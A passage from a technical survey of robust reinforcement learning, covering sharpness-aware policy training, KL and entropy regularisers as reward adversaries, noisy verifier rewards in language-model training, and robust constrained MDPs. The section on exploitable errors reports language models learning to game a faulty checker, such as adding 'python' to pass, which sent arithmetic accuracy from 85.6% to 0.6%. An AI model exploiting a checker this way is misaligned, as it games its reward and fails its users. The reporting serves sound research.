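Lee and Yoon offer only an informal argument for robustness to changed dynamics and rewards. They reason that altered dynamics change the rewards the agent receives, and that a policy at a flat maximum should be less sensitive to such changes.

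### Tests with changed actions, dynamics and rewards

Lee and Yoon trained SAM+PPO only in the nominal environment and compared it with PPO, RARL and RNAC, a robust actor-critic method that uses an uncertainty set of kernels. They trained each method five times. The table gives average returns after one change at a time: Gaussian action noise with standard deviation 0.2, a torso 20% heavier, or friction 12% lower.

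| Task and change | PPO | RNAC | RARL | SAM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, action noise | 1,469 | 2,014 | 3,412 | 4,949 |
| HalfCheetah, heavier torso | 3,865 | 4,844 | 6,016 | 6,210 |
| HalfCheetah, lower friction | 4,774 | 5,422 | 6,516 | 6,539 |
| Hopper, action noise | 1,467 | 1,321 | 1,645 | 2,312 |
| Hopper, heavier torso | 1,556 | 1,759 | 3,078 | 3,508 |
| Hopper, lower friction | 1,580 | 679 | 2,161 | 2,728 |
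| Walker2d, action noise | 607 | 652 | 764 | 2,033 |
| Walker2d, heavier torso | 782 | 741 | 4,343 | 5,284 |
| Walker2d, lower friction | 4,756 | 3,844 | 2,828 | 5,134 |

SAM+PPO had the highest return in every row, but it also did better than PPO when nothing changed. On HalfCheetah, lower friction hardly affected either agent, so SAM+PPO's lead there reflects better ordinary performance. The results with action noise are clearer evidence of robustness, since PPO lost 69% of its return on HalfCheetah and SAM+PPO lost 24%. SAM+PPO's lead over RARL is less certain, because RARL's return on HalfCheetah without any change was 4,996 in the comparison with action noise but about 6,560 in the other two, and Lee and Yoon do not explain the difference.

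The protection also has limits. When friction was 24% above nominal, SAM+PPO's return on Hopper fell from 3,588 to 1,571, though PPO's fell to 581. None of these tests searched for the worst disturbance. In the tests with false observations, the worst disturbance did far more damage than random noise.

To test robustness to reward noise, Lee and Yoon added noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 to every reward during training, then tested the agents without it. On Walker2d, the noise reduced PPO's return from 4,780 to 2,204 and SAM+PPO's from 5,120 to 4,226. Because the noise averages to zero, it doesn't change which policy is optimal. The test therefore shows that SAM+PPO learns better than PPO from noisy rewards, but it doesn't show whether SAM+PPO can handle rewards that are systematically wrong.

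Lee and Yoon also added SAM to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO. SAM raised the return on HalfCheetah with action noise from 1,502 to 3,975. Their scores for TRPO under changed mass and friction are identical to those for PPO, so these rows are not separate evidence. On Hopper, a radius d of 0.01 worked best, while 0.005 brought little benefit and 0.05 made training unstable.

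### Random changes to the weights

Researchers perturbed policy weights before they used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), often for exploration. Parameter-space noise randomly changes the policy's weights, typically once per episode, so the agent tries a new behaviour consistently instead of jittering from step to step as it does with independent action noise. Matthias Plappert and coauthors showed in 2017 that this can help several standard algorithms learn. Their results concern exploration, not performance after the environment changes.

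An evolution strategy is closer to robust training. It creates many randomly changed copies of the weights, measures the return of each, and moves the weights towards the changes that gave high returns. It therefore maximises the average return over random weight changes instead of the return at θ itself. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the sharp peak in the earlier example averages 6 and the flat one 8.96, so the flat peak is better under this objective. Joel Lehman and coauthors reported in 2018 that humanoid walking policies trained this way were more robust to weight changes than policies trained with gradients. This result does not show that they are also robust to changes in mass or friction.

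The average and the worst case can also differ greatly when there are many weights. Suppose a policy has 10,000 weights but only one affects the return, which has the same sharp peak as before as a function of that weight. A random change of total length 0.2 then lowers the return by only 0.0004 on average, because very little of the change falls on that weight, while the worst change of the same length lowers it by 4.

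*Robust Policy Gradient Optimization through Parameter Perturbation in Reinforcement Learning* perturbs the weights only while computing updates, as SAM does, so the agent collects data with unperturbed weights. Its stated aims are to avoid premature convergence and improve generalisation.

### Flatness depends on how the network is written down

Two networks can represent the same policy but differ in flatness. Suppose a robot's motor command is u = w₂ · max(0, w₁x). With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and x = 1, increasing w₂ by 0.1 raises the command by 0.1. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the network gives the same command as before for every x, but the same increase in w₂ raises the command at x = 1 by 1. The second network looks much sharper, although it would cope with a heavier load just as well as the first.

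*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) raised this objection for supervised learning. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), the rescaling works for any network with at least one layer of such max(0, ·) units. Lee and Yoon's networks use tanh units, which do not allow this exact rescaling. But a trainer can still express any network's weights on a different scale, which also changes the measured flatness.

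Lee and Yoon do not address the objection, but the product in their inequality partly accounts for it. For a single motor command, making the Jacobian larger shrinks the flat region by about the same factor, so ‖M‖ · E hardly changes. SAM has no such correction, since it always moves the weights by the same distance d, which may change one network's behaviour only slightly and another's a lot.

One reply is to measure weight changes by their effect on the network's output. Kim, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fisher SAM*, do this with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each combination of weight changes. For a Gaussian policy with fixed covariance Σ, the squared size of a weight change w becomes

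wᵀFw = average over states of (M(s)w)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (M(s)w)

which is approximately twice the average KL divergence between the original and the changed policy. The adversary's set is then close to a KL ball around the policy, except that the limit applies to the average over states and the adversary can reach only policies that the network can represent. Both versions of the network in the motor example now have the same flatness.

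The exact Fisher matrix is impractical for large networks because the method needs its inverse, and with 10,000 weights the matrix has 100 million entries. *Monge SAM* (2025) explains that Fisher SAM therefore uses only an approximation of the diagonal. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) finds that an estimated diagonal makes sharpness much more stable under rescaling, but not fully independent of it.

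Even a measure that ignores the scaling would not prove that flatness causes the robustness. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer networks in supervised learning. In some cases, some of the flattest networks failed on new data, yet sharpness-aware training still found networks that worked, so its benefits there must have had another source. Lee and Yoon's measurements allow the same explanation. SAM reduced the largest curvature at the optimum from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah but only from 131 to 81 on Hopper, where the return with a heavier torso still more than doubled.

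## Perturbed rewards and regularised policies

Regularisers such as soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions, or a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, mostly serve to encourage exploration and stabilise learning. They also protect the agent against changes in the reward, because an agent that maximises its regularised return also maximises its worst return over a set of altered reward functions. It does not need to train against an adversary. The smoothness penalty for false observations instead compares the policy's behaviour across neighbouring states, rather than comparing the policy with a reference in the same state.

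### From a penalty to an adversary

Suppose the agent makes a single decision. Action a earns r(a), the reference policy π₀ takes it with probability π₀(a), and the agent maximises

Σ π(a) · r(a) − (1/β) · KL(π‖π₀)

where a small β means a strong penalty. Now imagine an adversary that subtracts d(a) from the reward of each action. A negative d(a) raises the reward. The adversary's budget is

Σ π₀(a) · exp( β·d(a) ) ≤ 1

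For every d within this budget,

β · Σ π(a) · d(a) − KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π₀(a) · exp(β·d(a)) / π(a) ) ≤ ln Σ π₀(a) · exp(β·d(a)) ≤ 0

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The adversary can therefore lower the expected reward by at most (1/β) · KL(π‖π₀), which is exactly the penalty. It does this much damage by choosing

d(a) = (1/β) · ln( π(a)/π₀(a) )

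If π never takes some action, this formula raises that action's reward without limit, and the adversary can get arbitrarily close to the full damage but can't reach it. Whether or not π takes every action, maximising the penalised reward is the same as maximising the worst value of Σ π(a) · ( r(a) − d(a) ) over all perturbations d within the budget.

In the signal example, suppose β = 2 and the reference policy π₀ is uniform over the three actions. The best policy takes each action with probability proportional to π₀(a) · exp(β·r(a)). The weights exp(2), exp(1.2) and exp(0) are 7.39, 3.32 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the table.

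| Action | Reward | Probability | Worst reduction d | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 1 | 0.631 | 0.319 | 0.681 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 0.284 | −0.081 | 0.681 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 0.085 | −0.681 | 0.681 |

This policy earns 0.801 on average with the original rewards and at least 0.681 after any change within the budget. An agent that always matches earns 1 with the original rewards but is guaranteed only 0.451, because the adversary can cut the reward for matching by almost 0.549 if it raises the other two rewards enough. A uniformly random agent earns 0.533 with the original rewards and is guaranteed the same amount after any change within the budget.

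After the worst change, all three actions are worth 0.681, so the agent cannot gain by changing its probabilities under these rewards. The adversary already does the most damage possible against those probabilities, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The agent's probabilities still matter, because if it switched to always matching, the adversary would concentrate its cuts on that action.

The budget also forces the adversary to raise some rewards to lower others, because the average of d under the reference cannot exceed 0. The set therefore excludes a cut of 0.1 in all three rewards. After such a cut, the regularised policy would still earn 0.701, more than its guarantee, but the uniform policy would earn 0.433, less than its guarantee. The set contains exactly the changes for which every policy's guarantee holds.

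### Many decisions

For a sequence of decisions, the penalised return of a policy π is

E[ Σ γᵗ · ( r(sₜ,aₜ) − (1/β) · ln( π(aₜ|sₜ)/π₀(aₜ|sₜ) ) ) ]

It equals the policy's worst ordinary return when the adversary subtracts d(s,a) from each reward and the one-decision budget applies separately in each state. The adversary can treat the states separately because changing rewards does not change how often the policy visits each state. In the signal example with γ = 0.9, the guaranteed return is 6.81.

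Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove this for stationary policies and a fixed transition kernel. Their result covers a reward that differs between training and use, provided the actions still lead to the same places. For the optimal regularised policy, the worst reduction is Q(s,a) − V(s), the amount by which an action's value exceeds that of the state. Here

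V(s) = (1/β) · ln Σ π₀(a|s) · exp( β·Q(s,a) )

and Q follows from V as in an ordinary MDP.

In the two-route example, with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the edge is worth 3.55 and the field 4.78, so the agent takes the long route slightly more often than the short one. It goes forward with probability 0.95 at the edge and 0.69 in the field, because a mistake at the edge is worse. Once β exceeds about 0.14, the short route becomes the more likely choice.

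Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, had already proved a more general duality for any concave objective defined on how often the agent visits each state-action pair, including some objectives for imitating an expert. In their version, the adversary incurs a penalty for changing the original reward, determined by the regulariser, instead of facing a fixed limit on the change.

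They also prove that the regularised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward in the ordinary, unpenalised sense. This is a weaker statement than it seems. Under a condition that soft actor-critic's regulariser meets, the worst-case reward has the form

r*(s,a) = V(s) − γ · Σ P(s'|s,a) · V(s')

With this reward, every action in s has the value V(s), so every policy is optimal. The regularised policy differs from the others in its guarantee over the whole set.

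### How the regulariser shapes the set

With a KL penalty, the adversary can reduce the reward of a single action by at most (1/β) · ln(1/π₀(a)). In the signal example, this limit is 0.549 for β = 2 and 0.110 for β = 10. A stronger penalty (smaller β) protects against larger changes, and actions that are rare under the reference policy π₀ can lose more reward than common ones.

Soft actor-critic uses an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. The entropy of a policy, −Σ π(a) ln π(a), differs from its negative KL divergence to the uniform policy only by a constant. The best policy is therefore the same as with a KL penalty to the uniform policy, but the constant changes which reward changes are allowed. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, derive a budget without the reference probabilities, Σ exp(β·d(a)) ≤ 1 in the notation used here.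 Leaving all rewards unchanged violates this budget, since three actions with d = 0 give a sum of 3. In the signal example, the worst change within the budget raises all three rewards to 1.230, which is higher than any of the original rewards.

Brekelmans and colleagues point out that a policy is then only "robust" to increases in reward, and that stronger regularisation can appear to reduce robustness. Using the KL divergence to the uniform policy removes both oddities without changing the policy.

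They also study a family of divergences that includes the KL divergence. In an example with two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8, one divergence in the family allowed larger reward changes than the KL divergence at the same β. Another allowed much smaller changes and produced a deterministic policy. The agent was then no longer indifferent between the two actions, because the one it never took remained worse even after the adversary's change.

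A designer can also start from the set and derive the penalty. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) limits the vector of reward changes in each state to length at most ρ. The worst loss is then ρ · ‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of squared action probabilities. With ρ = 0.5 in the signal example, the best policy matches with probability 0.843, waits with probability 0.157 and never errs. It guarantees 0.508, compared with 0.5 for always matching. If ρ is below 0.4, always matching is best.

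Randomising is worthwhile because the adversary can shift its cuts between actions. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) instead gives every state-action pair its own ball of reward distributions and uses a simulator to plan with the lowest mean in each ball. If all the means fall by the same amount in the signal example, the agent expects less reward but still matches every time.

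*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a converse result. For any set of reward functions, maximum-entropy learning with a suitable reward finds a policy that is optimal against the whole set. But that reward is ln π*(a|s), where π* is the robust policy, so constructing the reward requires solving the robust problem first.

### Maximum entropy and changed dynamics

For a fixed policy, a change in the kernel has the same effect as some change in the reward. If the real kernel is P̃ and the policy's value under it is Ṽ, the policy earns the same in the nominal environment when each reward falls by

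d(s,a) = γ · Σ ( P(s'|s,a) − P̃(s'|s,a) ) · Ṽ(s')

The reward guarantee therefore also holds for every kernel for which these reductions stay within the budget. A floor that makes every action worse does not qualify, because all its reductions are positive.

Eysenbach and Levine claim a different kind of protection, for episodes of T steps with positive rewards. Their theorem requires the agent to train on a pessimistic reward,

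(1/T) · ln r(s,a) + H(s,a)

where H(s,a) is the entropy of the next state. If J is the resulting maximum-entropy objective, then T · exp(J) is a lower bound on the policy's worst score, counting reward and entropy, over a set of kernels. The logarithm makes a single low reward expensive. Two rewards of 1 and 0.01 add up to 1.01, but without the entropy terms the bound is only 0.2.

A kernel P̃ belongs to the set if the sum over the episode of

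ln Σ P(s'|s,a) / P̃(s'|s,a)

is at most ε on average, where the inner sum runs over all actions and next states. The adversary may spend this allowance on large changes in a few states or small ones in many. For discrete actions, Eysenbach and Levine give ε as T times the average entropy of the action and the next state combined. A larger entropy bonus therefore increases ε.

But this divergence is not zero when P̃ equals P. Every ratio is then 1, so each step contributes the logarithm of the number of action and next-state pairs. The sum of the two entropies equals this logarithm only if actions and transitions are both uniformly random. So by these formulas, the nominal environment itself usually lies outside the set, and environments very close to it may too. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that maximum-entropy learning may not be robust over more conventional sets, such as KL balls,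 and that computing H(s,a) requires some knowledge of the kernel unless the noise is the same everywhere.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. On robots with altered mass, maximum-entropy learning with a large entropy bonus did at least as well as Tessler and colleagues' two action-robust methods, over five training runs. In a simulated peg-insertion task, Eysenbach and Levine searched for the hole displacement that most hurt each policy. The maximum-entropy and ordinary policies both succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy solved the task, and at larger displacements neither did.

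The maximum-entropy agent probably did better because it had learned several ways to do each task. When a new obstacle blocked the route that the ordinary agent always took, some of the maximum-entropy agent's routes still worked. Adding noise to the ordinary agent's actions was a poor substitute, because it also pushed the agent into penalised areas. In another test, Eysenbach and Levine displaced an object partway through the episode, and only the agent with the largest entropy bonus coped with large displacements.

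Their test with adversarial rewards is less informative. The worst-case reward in their set is r(s,a) − ln π(a|s), whose expected sum is exactly the maximum-entropy objective. The test therefore scored the maximum-entropy agent on the objective it was trained to maximise, while the ordinary agent was trained on a different one.

### Why uncertain transitions need a second penalty

Cutting the reward by 0.1 lowers the return from that step by 0.1, whatever happens later. A change in the transition probabilities lowers the return only if it leads to worse states, so its effect depends on the value function. A regulariser that depends only on action probabilities cannot measure this effect.

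Derman and colleagues therefore add a penalty that includes the values. In each state they allow reward changes of length up to ρ and changes in the transition probabilities of length up to κ. The policy's worst-case value satisfies

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · ( r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s'|s,a) · V(s') ) − ( ρ + γκ·‖V‖ ) · ‖π(·|s)‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of squared state values. They call the result a twice regularised MDP, since it penalises both the policy and the value function. The nominal kernel and the current values are enough to compute the right-hand side, so no search for the worst kernel is necessary. On a grid of 25 cells, evaluating a policy this way took 0.02 seconds, while solving the minimisation problems of the robust Bellman equation took 54.8 seconds and gave the same values.

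A drawback of the simple formula is that it allows changes that do not sum to zero, so the altered "probabilities" need not add up to 1. In the signal example, a biased coin does not hurt an agent that always matches, yet with κ = 0.01, ρ = 0 and γ = 0.9 the formula lowers the agent's value from 10 to 8.87. If the changes had to sum to zero, the penalty would depend only on how far the state values lie from their average, and would be zero here because both signals have the same value.

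The value update is also a contraction only if κ is small. Derman and colleagues require κ to be below (1−γ)/(γ√S), where S is the number of states, and add a condition that keeps the update from falling when values rise. For 25 states and γ = 0.99, the limit on κ is about 0.002. The limit shrinks as the number of states grows, although other measures of length weaken or remove this dependence. Derman and colleagues also developed a version of Q-learning with both penalties and a way to estimate the value term when a table of values would be too large.

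If the rewards are uncertain but the transitions are not, policy-gradient training needs only experience from the nominal environment, because neither the penalty nor the adversary affects the transitions. Derman and colleagues could not extend their policy-gradient formula to uncertain transitions in the same way, because the penalty and the values then depend on each other.

### False rewards during training

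So far, the agent has trained on one reward and may face another once deployed. An agent can also receive incorrect rewards during training while the true reward, by which its users judge it, stays the same. In that case, if the agent can work out how the errors arise, it does not need to hedge against every possible reward.

For rewards of 0 or 1, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe the errors by two rates. A true 0 appears as 1 with probability p, a false positive, and a true 1 appears as 0 with probability q, a false negative. If these rates are the same for all actions, then

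E[observed reward] = p + (1−p−q) · true reward

As long as p + q is below 1, better actions still have higher observed rewards on average. At p + q = 1 the observed reward carries no information, and above 1 it favours the worse actions. Below 1, a learner that knows both rates can use

corrected reward = (observed reward − p) / (1−p−q)

which is right on average. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, an observed 1 becomes 1.286 and an observed 0 becomes −0.143. The denominator magnifies the noise, so the correction becomes unreliable as p + q approaches 1.

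For a single decision, constant error rates do not change which policy is best, but they change the best regularised policy. They shrink the differences between rewards by the factor 1−p−q, which has the same effect as shrinking β by that factor. If waiting in the signal example gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 reduce the effective β from 2 to 1.4. The agent then matches with probability 0.550 instead of 0.631, and its true average reward falls from 0.801 to 0.739. In tasks of variable length, the constant p can do further harm by rewarding the agent for prolonging an episode.

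### Evidence from language models

The best recent evidence comes from language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, each answer counts as one action, and a program or a second model checks it and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer. Checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. For example, a program may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a model may accept a wrong answer that opens with a confident phrase.

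Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, with deliberately corrupted rewards that had a false-positive rate of 0.2. The false-negative rate was 0.05 for answers in a standard format and 0.45 for answers in an unusual one. This difference violates the assumption of constant rates. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Training | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
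|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.3 |
| Corrupted rewards, no correction | 40.7 | 17.6 |
| Corrected reward | 67.7 | 31.2 |
| Correction with false-negative rate only | 68.1 | 31.9 |

Training without a correction made the model worse than not training it. The method in the last row multiplies the update for each accepted answer by q and for each rejected answer by q − 1. On average, these weights cancel for correct answers and push the model away from incorrect ones. The method does not require p, and Cai and colleagues estimate q by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers.

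The noise correction may not explain the whole gain. Standard training in this field subtracts the average reward for the same question from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues point out that this normalisation would cancel the corrected-reward formula entirely, so they insert the corrections after the point where it would occur. As a result, the corrected runs also differ from the uncorrected one in how they scale rewards.

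*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that such corrections assume independent errors and accurate estimates of the error rates, whereas a rule-based checker makes the same mistake every time. The test with format-dependent errors partly addresses this objection, but its errors were still artificial. Tolerance also depends on the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong reference answers in mathematics and science, but on graph problems their performance suffered at 50%, as did that of Llama models.

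### Errors that the learner can exploit

Reward errors do the most harm when the learner can cause them. If the checker in the signal example always rewards waiting, then waiting earns an observed reward of 1, while matching earns only 0.8. The agent learns to wait, and the correction for constant error rates still ranks waiting above matching.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, find the same pattern in a survey of 58 studies of language models. In one study, random errors on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker wrongly accepted such answers only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The overall error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor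 of how much the errors will harm the model.

A KL penalty limits this damage if the harmful answers are rare under the reference policy. Suppose a share m of the reference's answers contain a phrase that the checker wrongly accepts, and the checker makes no other errors. The true reward is then the observed reward minus 1 for those answers, which is a reward perturbation of the kind that the penalty guards against, apart from a constant. It follows that the best penalised policy's true average reward is at most

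(1/β) · ln( 1 + m · (exp(β) − 1) )

below that of the reference. For m = 0.001, this is 0.003 with β = 2 and 0.31 with β = 10. But the stronger penalty also slows legitimate progress. With a perfect checker, a model whose reference answers are correct 10% of the time would reach 45% with β = 2 and over 99.9% with β = 10.

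## Perturbed costs and safety constraints

If a designer subtracts a penalty for accidents from the reward, the agent may accept more accidents in exchange for better performance. A constrained MDP puts a fixed limit on this trade. Each step produces a cost c(s,a) as well as a reward, for example 1 when a robot's joint moves too fast and 0 otherwise, and the agent solves

max over π of J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ B

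where J_r is the expected return, J_c the expected discounted sum of costs, and B the cost budget. Because the constraint limits an average, single episodes may still exceed B.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common solution method, Lagrangian relaxation, which puts a price λ on cost:

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of J_r(π) − λ · ( J_c(π) − B )

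Training alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight on cost and adjusting that weight, which tends to rise when the cost exceeds the budget and fall otherwise.

In the signal example, suppose x and y cost 0.2 each, waiting is free, and the budget is 0.25 per step. Matching every time costs 0.2 per step, which is within the budget, so the Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint falls to 0 and the agent still earns 1 per step.

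### Errors in the cost signal

If x and y may really cost up to 0.1 more than the recorded 0.2, they cost 0.3 in the worst case, and matching every time exceeds the budget of 0.25. The agent can match only 0.25/0.3 = 5/6 of the time, and earns 5/6 + 0.6/6 = 0.933 per step. To earn this, it must randomise or keep count, because the best deterministic stationary policy within the budget matches one signal and waits at the other, for a reward of 0.8.

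At the higher cost, matching is worth 1 − 0.3λ and waiting is worth 0.6, so the two are equal at λ = 4/3. When λ is lower, the agent always matches, which exceeds the budget by 0.05 and raises λ. When λ is higher, the agent always waits, which leaves 0.25 of the budget unused and lowers λ five times as fast. If the agent responds optimally to each λ, it therefore matches in about five updates out of six. The average cost over training is then close to the budget, but each individual policy either exceeds the budget or leaves it unused.

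The trainer doesn't need to train an adversary to handle perturbed costs. If each cost may rise by a known amount, the worst case for any policy is that they all do, so the trainer can add these amounts to the recorded costs and solve an ordinary constrained MDP. For instance, if waiting might also cost 0.1, the agent could act three times in four and would earn 0.9.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust learning algorithms, treats errors in the cost signal separately from changes in observations, actions and dynamics. Even when the cost signal is accurate, those other changes can alter the cost the agent incurs by changing what it does or where it ends up. Their effect on cost can differ greatly from their effect on reward. For example, with the original costs, false signals reduce the matching agent's reward from 1 to 0, but its cost stays at 0.2 because a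 wrong action costs as much as a right one.

### Two worst cases

A changed transition kernel can affect reward and cost in opposite directions. Suppose a robot earns reward for distance and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. A headwind reduces the distance, while a tailwind pushes the robot over the limit. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, name this difference between the worst cases as a reason why robust constrained problems are hard. The robust problem has a separate worst case for each quantity:

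max over π of min over P in U of J_r(π,P), subject to max over P in U of J_c(π,P) ≤ B

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) extends this to several constraints, each with its own worst case. The robot's guaranteed return then accounts for the headwind and its guaranteed cost accounts for the tailwind, although the two winds never blow at the same time.

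A trainer can also combine the return and the constraint costs into a single Lagrangian objective, as *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does, and search for the environment where that objective is lowest. This can miss a constraint violation if the multiplier λ starts too low. Suppose a policy has return 6 and cost 1 in the headwind, return 11 and cost 4 in the tailwind, and a cost budget of 3. The Lagrangian objective is 6 + 2λ in the headwind and 11 − λ in the tailwind, so the headwind is worse whenever λ is below 5/3. If the trainer then adjusts λ using only the worst environment, it lowers λ further because the headwind's cost of 1 is under budget, and it misses the violation in the tailwind.

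In an ordinary constrained MDP, the agent can mix two policies to obtain any mixture of their returns and costs, so a single Lagrange multiplier is enough to find the best trade-off. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) points out that the set of achievable returns and costs need not be convex when each policy faces its own worst-case kernel. Swapping the maximum over policies and the minimum over multipliers may then change the answer, so there may be no multiplier that leads to the best policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* does not assume that the two orders give the same answer.

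For rectangular sets, *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) proves that a policy using only the current state and a running record of cost can do as well as one using the full history, though it may have to randomise. All four works assume a given uncertainty set of kernels. To apply them, a trainer has to compute the worst case, either from nominal data, as the contamination set allows, or with a controllable simulator.

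### Two perturbed next states for every transition

Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, estimate both worst cases from nominal data. Their uncertainty set contains every kernel that an adversary can produce by moving the nominal next-state probability at an average transport cost of at most ε. Wasserstein sets are a special case, and the derivation uses the same dual form as SCPO. The method replaces the search for a worst kernel with a search for two functions. One maps each observed next state to a state with a low reward value, and the other maps it to a state with a high cost value. Training works as follows:

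1. The agent acts in the nominal environment and stores each transition with its reward and cost.
2. Two small networks learn the perturbations. For a stored transition from s to s', they propose next states g_r(s') and g_c(s').
3. The reward estimate moves towards r + γV_r(g_r(s')), and the cost estimate towards c + γV_c(g_c(s')).
4. A standard algorithm for constrained problems updates the policy from the two estimates.

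The agent never visits the perturbed states, so the method needs neither a controllable simulator nor an adversary that acts during data collection.

In the experiments, the networks rescale the observed change in each dimension of the state by 2% on average. If a joint moves from 0.50 to 0.60 radians, increasing that change by 2% puts the joint at 0.602. A dimension that did not change is unaffected, so these perturbations cannot represent a gust of wind that starts a stationary robot moving.

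### What the theorem guarantees

Queeney and colleagues state that the perturbed targets equal the robust Bellman targets. A policy that solves the resulting problem exactly would keep its expected cost within the budget for every kernel in the set. They assume that the set is rectangular, that the expected values are finite, and that some way of moving the probability attains the worst case. The value functions may be discontinuous, but the adversary must be able to reach the worse value at each jump.

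These assumptions are not quite enough, because the worst kernel may split the probability of a single outcome. In the earlier example of a robot that lands exactly on a mark, that kernel moves the robot a metre forward one time in ten. A function assigns only one perturbed state to the mark, so it can at most shift the robot by 0.1 metres every time. The proof omits this case by treating the worst-case plan as a function of the next state.

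The gap matters in practice because all the test tasks have deterministic dynamics, and for such tasks the method, like SCPO, does not prepare the agent for rare large shifts. The implementation departs from the theorem in two more ways. It applies the perturbation budget to the average over all stored transitions instead of to each state-action pair, so the adversary can make larger changes at the most sensitive moments. It also clips each change at 4%, twice the average size.

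### Averaging over random perturbations

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) had already proposed a milder method, RAMU, that does not train perturbation networks. For each stored transition, RAMU draws five random perturbations, which change each dimension of the movement by 10% on average, and computes a target for each. It then averages the targets, giving more weight to worse outcomes. In the main setting, the weights from worst to best are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06.

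For example, if the five cost targets are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, their plain average is 6 and their weighted average is 7.9. If the five reward targets had the same values, their weighted average would be 4.1, because the lowest target would get the largest weight. The method uses the same five perturbed states for both worst cases, sorting them once by reward and once by cost.

Queeney and Benosman prove that this weighting is equivalent to a worst case over distributions. The adversary can only make the harmful kernels in the trainer's chosen distribution more likely, up to a limit set by the weighting, and it can do so differently for reward and cost. The value updates remain contractions. RAMU needs no controllable simulator either, and its protection depends on how well the chosen perturbations resemble real disturbances.

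### How often the constraint held

Both teams used the same five simulated tasks, in which a cart swings up a pole, a two-legged walker walks or runs, and a four-legged robot walks or runs. Each episode has 1,000 steps, and the agent may violate a limit on position, joint speed or joint angle in 100 of them on average. After the agents had trained for a million steps in the nominal environment, the teams varied the length of the pole, the length of the walker's torso or the density of the four-legged robot's torso.

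The table gives the share of tests in which a policy kept its average cost within the budget. Reward and cost are relative to standard safe learning, which ignores changes in the environment. For action replacement, an adversary trained to raise costs chose the action on 5% or 10% of training steps.

| Method | Constraint met | Reward | Cost | Extra access in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
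| Optimal Transport Perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 | None |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 | None |
| Action replacement, 5% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 | Adversary acts |
| Action replacement, 10% | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 | Adversary acts |
| Domain randomisation, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 | Controllable simulator |
| Domain randomisation, other parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 | Controllable simulator |

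Optimal Transport Perturbations were as safe as the stronger action replacement and earned a higher reward, and the agent did not have to execute harmful actions to learn. On the four-legged robot, action replacement had almost no cost in the tests but the highest cost during training. Domain randomisation earned the best reward when the trainer varied the right parameter, but otherwise helped little. Even with the right parameter, it broke the constraint more often than the other robust methods, possibly because it optimises average performance.

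Some of RAMU's benefit comes from the perturbations alone. Agents met the constraint in 74% of tests when a plain average replaced the pessimistic weights.

Results also depend on how the algorithm enforces the constraint. Those in the table come from a switching algorithm, which reduces cost whenever the estimated cost exceeds the budget and otherwise raises reward. With a Lagrangian method, Optimal Transport Perturbations met the constraint in 92% of tests, compared with 62% for standard safe learning. But the Lagrange multiplier adjusts slowly, so the robust agents stayed within the budget for only 91% of training, compared with 98% with the switching algorithm.

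### Disagreement between simulators

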